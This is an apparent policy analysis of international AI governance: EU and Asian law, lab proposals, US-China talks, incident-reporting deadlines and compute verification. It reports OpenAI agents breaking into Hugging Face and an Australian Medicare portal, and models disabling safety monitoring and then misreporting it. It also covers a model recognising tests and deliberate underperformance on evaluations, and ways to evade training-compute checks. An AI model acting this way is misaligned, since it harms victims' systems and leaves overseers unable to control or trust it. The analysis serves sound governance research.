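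### The Code of Practice and enforcement

Companies can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of models with systemic risk to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also normally let independent evaluators test the model. A developer that discovers a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model has five days to report it to the Commission.

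The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the list the Commission published in August 2025. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and has to prove its compliance in some other way.

Mistral shows the limits of the Code, since it signed and still came last in the AI Safety Index. But the Code lets a company give its safety framework to the Commission without publishing the full text, so Mistral may have done more than the reviewers could see. Their evidence also ended two months before the Commission could enforce these duties. If Mistral is still near the bottom in a year, that will be a much worse sign for European regulation.

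Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so even a small developer could face a serious penalty.

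As of early December 2026, the Commission appeared not to have announced any fine under these powers or any request for information to a Chinese provider. It does not have to publish such requests, so it may have sent some privately. Four months is also a short time to bring a first case. The law already seems to have influenced American companies, since the Future of Life Institute found that five of them published or updated fuller safety frameworks as European and American deadlines approached.

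Collecting a fine from a company with no office or assets in Europe could be difficult. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the model's weights.

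### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and can apply to conduct abroad that affects Korean users. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The Act mainly regulates AI in ten sensitive areas, including health care, energy, recruitment and lending. OhmyNews reported that by September the science ministry had received only about ten requests to confirm whether a use fell within these areas.

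The Act also requires developers of very large models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The government set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is only about 6.4 × 10^25, so the duty probably covers few models, if any, from outside the United States. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which would be trivial for a company like Alibaba. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

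In South Korea, as in Italy, privacy law has affected Chinese developers more visibly than AI law has. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and restored them about two months later after making changes.

Japan relies mostly on persuasion. Under its AI Promotion Act of 2025, the government asks companies to cooperate with its policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice, but the Act does not provide for fines. A developer in Tokyo therefore has fewer enforceable safety duties than one in Paris, and promises less about outside audits than a company that has signed the Accord.

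### Where foreign rules are stricter or weaker than the Accord

European and Chinese regulators can stop a company from offering a product, which no auditor under the Accord can do. The CAC can refuse to register a chatbot, and the Commission can order a model off the market. European law also applies to Google and OpenAI, so these companies already face penalties for some failures that would have no legal consequence under the Accord alone.

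China's binding rules are weaker than the Accord on the dangers its signatories chose to emphasise. A Chinese developer can comply by keeping a public chatbot's answers legal, whereas the Accord calls for controls on hacking and on biological and chemical threats, starting during training. Neither China's current rules nor the Accord put an independent evaluator inside a laboratory throughout development, although the Accord's outside auditor is a step in that direction.

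European law is stronger than the Accord for models with systemic risk, because the law's duties are binding and the Commission can test a model without relying on an auditor hired by the company. The Accord goes further on internal oversight, because the Act itself does not require a dedicated board committee. If a Chinese laboratory trained a smaller model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and published the weights without offering a chatbot in China, the Interim Measures would not apply and the EU would not presume systemic risk. Unless the Commission designated the model, neither the Measures nor the Act would require anyone to test it for cyber or biological dangers before release.

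## Deciding what an international agreement must cover

An international agreement could cover models that fall outside the testing rules in both China and Europe. Its drafters would have to choose which governments to include and which activities to restrict, and one choice limits the other. Countries can benefit from warning each other about accidents regardless of which ones join, but a limit on training achieves little if a leading developer stays outside the agreement.

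### Which governments take part

Of the ten main developers outside the United States, five are Chinese, two are Emirati, and France, Canada and South Korea have one each. The table shows how many of these developers each of four kinds of agreement would include.

| Members | Non-US developers included | Who stays outside | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 5 of 10 | Every other country | Developers elsewhere can keep going, and other governments get no warnings |
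| Democracies | 3 of 10 | China, the UAE | Members that slow down lose ground to Chinese developers |
| Middle powers | 5 of 10 | United States, China | The agreement binds nobody at the frontier |
| Every country | 10 of 10, if all join | Nobody on paper | Slow talks and weak terms |

A US-China agreement would apparently cover every developer within about six months of the frontier, so it would do the most to ease the fear that restraint means losing the lead to a rival. Developers elsewhere are probably too far behind to exploit a slowdown of a few months, but Mistral or an Emirati laboratory could catch up during one that lasted several years. Washington and Beijing could deny them chips, but poorer countries already suspect that safety is an excuse to deny them technology. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan warned the UN Security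 Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

Amodei's September plan starts with coordination among companies in democracies. He accepts that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Like-minded governments could probably agree on a text quickly, but Chinese developers would gain ground while the members held back their own development.

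The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, objects that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, governance cannot be limited to one coalition. It wants the UN General Assembly to begin a process on verification, in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards. A body with broader legitimacy would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The institute is right about misuse, since criminals can use a model from any country. But its proposal would give an international body power over American companies, which the Trump administration has ruled out.

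Middle powers, such as Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, could act without waiting for the United States or China. Researchers linked to ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed an agreement among middle powers in 2025. Members would ban the development of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) at home and use trade restrictions to press other countries to join. They would have some leverage, because leading developers' chips depend on Dutch and Japanese machines and South Korean memory. But their exporters would lose major customers, and the United States could retaliate. Their best option may be to make access to their markets conditional on safety requirements, as the EU already does.

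A treaty open to every country would have the most legitimacy and leave criminals the fewest places to operate. Xi has urged the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI, according to Kanchwala. China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. But Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Roytburg reported. A treaty without the United States would cover most countries but few of the most capable models.

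The best starting point for limits on development is therefore a US-China agreement that other countries can join later. No other small group of countries includes the companies that could overtake a developer that slowed down. An agreement to share incident warnings needs more members from the start, since the victim of an accident could be anywhere.

### Which activities it restricts

A limit on AI training in one country can push the work elsewhere, because companies can rent computers abroad. Drafters would have to decide whether the limit applies to companies, data centres or both. If it covered only data centres in member countries, companies from those countries could train their models elsewhere. If it covered only companies from member countries, outside companies could still train models in those countries' data centres.

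Companies also use models internally before releasing them, to write code, run experiments and test other models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face at this stage, so an agreement limited to released products would not have covered the attack. The Accord covers monitoring during training, but an escaped agent may do damage in a country whose government has no right to see the company's audit.

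Automated AI research is the internal use of AI that a country would find hardest to give up on its own. A company that refrained could fall behind quickly, and its rivals could use their newest models for research without releasing any product that would reveal it. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for managing rapid capability growth and to prepare ways to check that both sides follow them.

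One permissive country can undermine every other country's rules on open-weight models. If twenty governments required tests for biological dangers before release and another did not, people everywhere could download untested models from that country. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy research institute, warns that terrorists could adapt open models to design pathogens, and that the internet is too large for anyone to find every source of risk.

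A ban on open weights would also hurt defenders. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when his staff tried to use closed American models against the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked them. The staff used an open Chinese model instead. A shared rule requiring testing and a delay before release, like the two weeks Z.ai took with GLM-5.3, would preserve more of the benefit to defenders than a ban would.

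Protecting the weights of closed models is awkward to negotiate because the likely thieves include the governments that would sign the agreement. American companies can promise better security, but only the Chinese government can promise that its agencies will not try to steal the weights, and the US government would have little reason to believe it. However, both governments want to keep powerful weights away from criminals, so they could agree on minimum protections without discussing their own espionage.

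Incident reporting is an international matter whenever the developer and the victim are in different countries. If those countries define an incident differently, the developer can obey its own country's law without informing the victim.

Company pledges do not bind armed forces, and the EU's AI Act excludes military systems. A government that requires human approval for its own weapons may fear reacting more slowly than an enemy that does not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. A government would find such limits easier to accept if its rival accepted them too.

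### Proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals on 30 November 2026. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, under this law, regulators could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it.

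The speed limit would at first be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, a company could use a significantly more capable model for safety work but not to improve its future frontier models. As a hypothetical example, a company finishes a model every four months, and each one makes its research 20% faster. Without a waiting period, the company would do as much work in the next four months as it could have done in 4.8 months at its old speed (4 × 1.2). With a 90-day wait, it would work for three months at the old speed and one at the new, which is equivalent to 4.2 months at the old speed, a loss of half a month's work at the new speed.

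In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated the effect with a much more detailed model. If the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, but they suggest that the speed limit would slow recursive self-improvement only modestly.

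Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout. Anthropic has also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The delay to capabilities is shorter than the delay to training because research continues while the training run waits.

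Lifland's main objection is that the United States probably needs an agreement with China, because he believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume it slowly if talks failed. Since a complete halt might use up the American lead in six to ten months, American negotiators would have less than a year, and China could gain by dragging out the talks.

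Amodei rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In his new essay, he says little about international coordination beyond restating his September plan and welcoming the US-China incident channel. A waiting period is still a good candidate for an agreement with China, because both sides could adopt the same number of days without first agreeing how dangerous each model is.

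In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead want limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, which society could relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main condition would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

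The post also gives a good reason for an agreement, which is that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. But it does not specify which governments would set the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

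In an internal meeting in October, Altman discussed three ways to govern superintelligence: an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; a merger of the main laboratories; and a single company so far ahead that it could stop the others. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that he preferred the international body and opposed the single dominant company. He also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind in the meantime.

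OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. According to Huxiu, they disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. It could settle technical definitions that governments might later adopt. But its members would all be American companies, so it would have the same gap in membership as the Accord.

### Proposals from employees, scientists and campaigners

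In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, noted that the letter did not define the methods of pacing. That probably made it easier to sign, but it also means the signatures are not evidence of agreement on waiting periods, limits on computing or any other specific rule.

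The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a far stricter plan in November 2025. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The restrictions could last decades, until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. MIRI offers intermediate stages because it does not expect governments to accept the whole plan soon.

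MIRI concedes that its treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, create some openings for authoritarian abuse and risk exposing secrets during inspections. Lifland lists the treaty among the deals he would like Washington to pursue. The treaty has the most complete scope of any proposal here, since it covers research as well as large training runs. The research ban is its weakest point politically, because governments would have to police ideas and small experiments as well as data centres.

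Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on more in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed several red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. Governments would still have to decide how much damage counts as serious. The red line on self-improvement resembles the exception that Gao Wen made in Hong Kong for systems that rewrite their own goals.

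| Proposal | Parties | Activities | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | US frontier companies, by law | Training, internal use, automated research, release, incident reports | Too little slowdown, and no international terms |
| OpenAI's principles | Frontier developers generally | Progress past capability thresholds | No parties, limits or penalties specified |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | United States and unspecified partners | Automated research | No method of pacing |
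| MIRI's draft treaty | Coalition led by the United States and China | Training and research | Gives up benefits and the US lead |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | All governments | Self-copying, self-improvement, weapons, cyberattacks | Binds no government |
| ControlAI-linked proposal | Middle powers first | Development of superintelligence | Leaves out both superpowers at first |

None of these proposals covers military use in much detail, and they cover open-weight release less than training. Yet a treaty that stopped new development would do nothing about models that people have already downloaded. Drafters would therefore need to combine several proposals.

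### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times, the first two meetings produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. But the two countries held their first dialogue on AI only in September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, according to China's commerce ministry.

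After the Washington summit, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", but this is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so it does not limit the talks to future systems. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

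The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Trump made clear that he did not want a broader exchange. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." He put the lead at a year or more, about twice what most public tests suggest.

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the next round of talks to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would be a modest but useful step. If CAISI and a Chinese laboratory both knew how to detect a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, each country's models would become a little safer, even if neither country promised to slow AI development.

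Several American specialists also favour small steps, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). At a Brookings Institution discussion in October, Kyle Chan suggested that the two governments start by sharing limited information about incidents, including by discussing ones already in the news. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought that technical exchanges could help without binding either side. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such talks. Their proposals are a good way to build trust, but sharing public information would not have warned anyone about an attack that a company had yet to disclose.

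The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced a third understanding, about military use. Bessent described it to CNBC in two ways, according to AsiaOne. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle on its own would break the first version, but it might be acceptable under the second if neither government considered the attack major.

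VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower commitment that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it. Beijing has not publicly accepted either of Bessent's versions, and without an agreed text, neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking its word.

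Trump's position is unclear. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he also told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations. The statements are compatible if he means that each country should write its own rules. That would allow an incident channel but not an international inspector.

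The dialogue has probably not met since September, although both governments had promised another exchange by November. Kanchwala, citing the South China Morning Post, wrote that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and that the status of the dialogue and the channel was unclear. Officials may have met privately. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and could discuss AI there.

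By early December, the two governments had announced a channel for incidents and reached a spoken understanding about military use. They had announced no limits on training, automated research or open-weight release, and no common rules on protecting weights. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The most realistic next step is for the two sides to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report, as Gong Ke recommended in Hong Kong.

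### What the UN and the national institutes can do

The UN Security Council can impose duties on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them. The General Assembly can hold negotiations and make recommendations, though it cannot force a company or a government to follow them. The UN's scientific panel on AI can summarise the evidence for countries that have no experts of their own, but it has no power to inspect laboratories.

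Amodei suggested to the Security Council in September that governments begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and later set up a global alert system. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids countries to develop such weapons by any method, but has no inspectors. A new ban would add little unless it also required AI developers to test their models and restrict dangerous ones.

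National AI institutes have more technical skill. An international network of these institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan and Australia. The institutes can compare testing methods and examine models together, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3. The network cannot make a company hand over a model or delay its release, and China is not a member.

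The Institute for Progress wants countries with such institutes to work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on technical methods of verification. They could do this without a treaty, and Chinese experts could take part in some of the work before Beijing made any formal commitment. The institutes could also serve as contact points for incidents. Australia is a member of the network but received no early warning through it when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system.

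### A worked example of incident reporting

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. When OpenAI discovered the entry cannot be determined from those dates, and this matters a great deal for any reporting deadline.

An agreement must first define an incident. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents. It counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it would probably not have covered an agent that only entered a portal. An agreement could instead cover any case in which an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission, even if it does no damage, and this definition would have covered the Medicare entry as soon as it happened.

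Drafters would also have to decide how the agreement should treat failures inside a company. Huxiu reported that, in October, two OpenAI models helping to repair systems wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring, then gave inaccurate accounts of what they had done. No foreign system was involved, so a prompt report to every government seems excessive. A regular summary would still help other developers look for the same fault.

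Two texts offer possible deadlines. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Anthropic proposed 15 days for serious security incidents in a framework it published in June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The table counts both periods from the day of discovery, first as if OpenAI had noticed the entry at once, then as if it had noticed only on 1 September, a date chosen for illustration. The last row adds a duty to check agents' activity logs within seven days.

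| Rule | Report due if OpenAI noticed on 18 June | Report due if it noticed on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days after discovery | 3 July | 16 September |
| 5 days after discovery | 23 June | 6 September |
| Log check within 7 days, then 5 days to report | 23 June | 30 June, if the check had revealed the entry |

Given OpenAI's late discovery, a 15-day deadline would have allowed it to report even later than it did, and the five-day deadline would have brought the report forward by only four days. A duty to check the logs makes much more difference, because a company no longer gains by not looking. A report by 30 June would have arrived 11 days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. It might have prompted OpenAI or its regulators to examine the agents' other activity, although nobody can know whether they would have found the problem in time.

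An agreement should specify who receives a report as well as how quickly it is sent. SB 53 sends reports to a California state office, the EU's Code sends them to the European Commission, and the US-China channel links only those two governments. None of these routes would take a report directly to the Australian government. The agreement should therefore require the developer to notify the affected organisation and a named contact in that organisation's government at the same time as its own government. If OpenAI had to wait for American officials to pass on the report, diplomatic caution could delay it by weeks.

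Other members could receive a shorter notice once the victim had fixed the weakness, since an early public description might help criminals exploit it. Companies will also report more readily if regulators count a prompt report in their favour when deciding penalties.

If the agent had entered a Chinese government system, even five days could have been too long. Chinese officials might have found the intrusion first and taken it for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, warned that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. The agreement should require a first warning within hours of discovering an intrusion into a government system or critical infrastructure, even if the developer knows only which system its agent entered and when.

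## Setting thresholds and verifying compliance across borders

An agreement that restricts new AI models should apply before a developer finishes training them, because nobody can reliably recall a model that others have copied. Many proposals therefore set a compute threshold above which a developer must declare a planned training run, get permission for it or not start it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set strict limits, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

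Developers know roughly how much compute a run will take before they start it, and two governments can calculate the figure in the same way. Large runs also need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can look for while the model is still in training. A high compute threshold exempts universities and small companies. But a model's danger also depends on how well its developer used the compute, which the threshold doesn't measure.

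### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

Suppose an agreement bans undeclared runs above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in South Korea's AI law. The number of chips that a violator would need follows from three steps:

1. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips a combined peak speed of 15,840 trillion operations a second, or 9.9 × 10^14 each. If training achieves 40% of the peak, each chip delivers about 4 × 10^14.
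2. Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^14 gives 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for one chip. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so finishing in that time takes about 29,000 chips.
3. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 40 megawatts (MW).

The 40% and the 1.4 kilowatts are assumptions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100s use about 6 MW, or 1.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, the site would use 35 MW.

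Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and they warn that AI systems could speed up this progress by automating research. The sixfold rate in the table is a hypothetical example of that faster progress.

| | Today | In two years, at threefold a year | In two years, at sixfold a year |
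|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the same capability | 10^26 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips for a 100-day run | 29,000 | 3,200 | 800 |
| Power | 40 MW | 4.5 MW | 1.1 MW |

These figures assume the same chips throughout. According to Scher and Thiergart, the work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a violator with new chips could need only 1.8 MW in the threefold case.

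The smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an open-source program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every site below that. The sample included only four of the smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the difference has a physical cause. A 10 MW site usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket.

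Inspectors would also have many more places to check. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If inspectors visited 200 randomly chosen sites a year, their chance of reaching a particular site that year would be 20% if there were 1,000 sites and 2% if there were 10,000.

A government could already stay under the 10 MW threshold by splitting a run between sites. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become practical at large scale, and suggest that a state could easily afford a 30% increase in cost. With that increase, the run in the example would need about 38,000 chips. Eight sites could share them, each drawing less than 7 MW.

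Drafters could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but a threshold of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, low enough to cover a run the size of Kimi K2.5's, would also cover many more developers. How urgently they need to lower it depends on the agreement's goal. If the goal is to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall every year. If the goal is only to slow the most capable developers, a high threshold stays useful for longer, because those developers also benefit from better algorithms and will probably still use the most compute.

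### Compute spent after initial training

A threshold that counts only pre-training now misses most of the training compute. Qian cited a projected split for OpenAI and Anthropic of 7% for pre-training and 55% for post-training. If one model followed that split, a developer could follow a pre-training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the limit in the example, with 7 × 10^26 FLOP of post-training. The ratio for a single model may be lower, because the projection covers whole companies.

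Drafters can fix part of this by counting all the compute that goes into a model's final weights, as California's SB 53 does. That total is harder to check when a developer starts from another developer's open-weight model or trains on another model's outputs, because much of the computing happened elsewhere.

Developers can also improve results without changing the weights. Many current models do better when they use more computation on each answer, so a country could respect every training limit and still gain capabilities by running an old model on more chips. It could also run thousands of copies to do AI research. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, therefore regards training compute as a defensible measure in the near term but not a permanent one. Research on verification has concentrated on training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for example, leaves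 the detection of unauthorised uses to future work.

### Triggers based on capability or company size

| Trigger | When it can apply | What a foreign government needs to check it | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Records of chips and their use | Better algorithms, distillation, splitting the run |
| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Access to the model | A model that performs badly on purpose |
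| Size of the developer | Before training | Reliable accounts or staff numbers | Staying small or dividing the company |

Capability tests measure the danger most directly. Kimi K2.5 used too little compute to trigger the European presumption, but a test of hacking skill would rate it the same as a larger model with the same ability. However, the tests come late, and a model may recognise that it is being tested, as Astra did about half the time. Scher and Thiergart add that a government testing a rival's model must be sure that it is testing the right model and that neither side can steal secrets during the test.

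Thresholds based on company size work badly across borders. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and revenue is easy to measure when a company publishes accounts. But DeepSeek competes with a small fraction of Anthropic's staff, and a military laboratory may have no revenue.

The best arrangement is probably to use compute as an early warning and capability tests to decide what a developer may do with the model. A company's size could determine how much paperwork it must file, but it shouldn't exempt a dangerous model.

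### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs that need different methods. Inspectors have to confirm that a country used its declared chips as it said, and that it has no large undeclared use of chips, whether at known data centres or hidden ones.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
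|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and sales records | Who owns which chips, and where | Usable now | The size and location of a country's computing |
| Inspection in person or by video | Missing, extra or moved chips | Usable now, with access | Site layout, customers, military work |
| Workload monitoring | Forbidden training on declared chips | Basic checks soon, strong ones after more research | Code, training methods, users' data |
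| Mechanisms built into chips | A chip's location and activity | Partly available, not yet secure against states | Potentially anything the chip processes |
| Satellites and intelligence | Hidden sites | Usable now for large sites | The watching country's own methods |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Usable now | Whatever the employee discloses |

### Declarations and inspections

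Each country would begin by listing its AI chips and their locations. Other members would compare the list with the sales records of chip designers and server makers, as MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks, and the gaps in public records show why. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest but would leave about a million untraced, enough for 34 runs like the one in the example.

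Many of the missing chips may be in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. Beijing may know about the smuggled chips, in which case it could declare them. It would be more willing to do so if Washington promised not to punish the owners.

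The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. In Plan A, its proposal for a joint US-China system of control, it estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Of 20.2 million chips, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000, enough for ten runs. The project expects that a secret effort with so few chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the monitored data centres would have far more. However, *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects.

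Once a site is on the list, inspectors can count its chips and install cameras to see whether any are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Inspectors could make some visits by video, directing a person with a camera around the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes these walkthroughs as relatively established and relatively invasive. It suggests trying such methods on export controls first, which would show how well they work before a treaty depends on them.

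Counting chips does not show how they are being used. A site that declares 10,000 chips and has exactly 10,000 passes the count even if all of them are training a forbidden model.

### Monitoring workloads

Inspectors can check how a site used its chips by comparing the total chip time available with the time the site can account for. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, for a total of a million chip-days. If it can prove what it did with 950,000 of them, the remaining 50,000 could have supplied at most about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. That is far too little for a run of 10^26 FLOP, although 60 such sites could reach that total by combining their unexplained chip-days.

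The hard part is proving what the site did with the other 950,000. Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, and the developer would keep a record of its training. Inspectors would then rerun parts of the training to check whether the recorded training produces that snapshot. Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory, since inspectors can't learn about hidden chips from snapshots of declared ones.

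Random snapshots would work well even against small runs. If a forbidden run used 29,000 of a country's 100,000 declared chips, ten random snapshots would have a 97% chance of including at least one of those chips. If it used only 800 chips, 300 snapshots would still give a 91% chance. Better algorithms therefore weaken checks on declared chips much less than they weaken the search for hidden ones.

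These odds hold only if inspectors can trust the snapshot and recognise what it shows. A government could design code or data to fool a partial rerun, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Rerunning work also exposes valuable training methods unless it happens in a data centre that both sides trust, and no such data centre exists. Power meters reveal less, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the meters could reliably identify training that a state was trying to disguise.

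Governments could instead make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but training across many groups requires sharing large model updates. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours. This method reveals very little about a company's work, though a violator could weaken it by compressing the updates or sending them less often.

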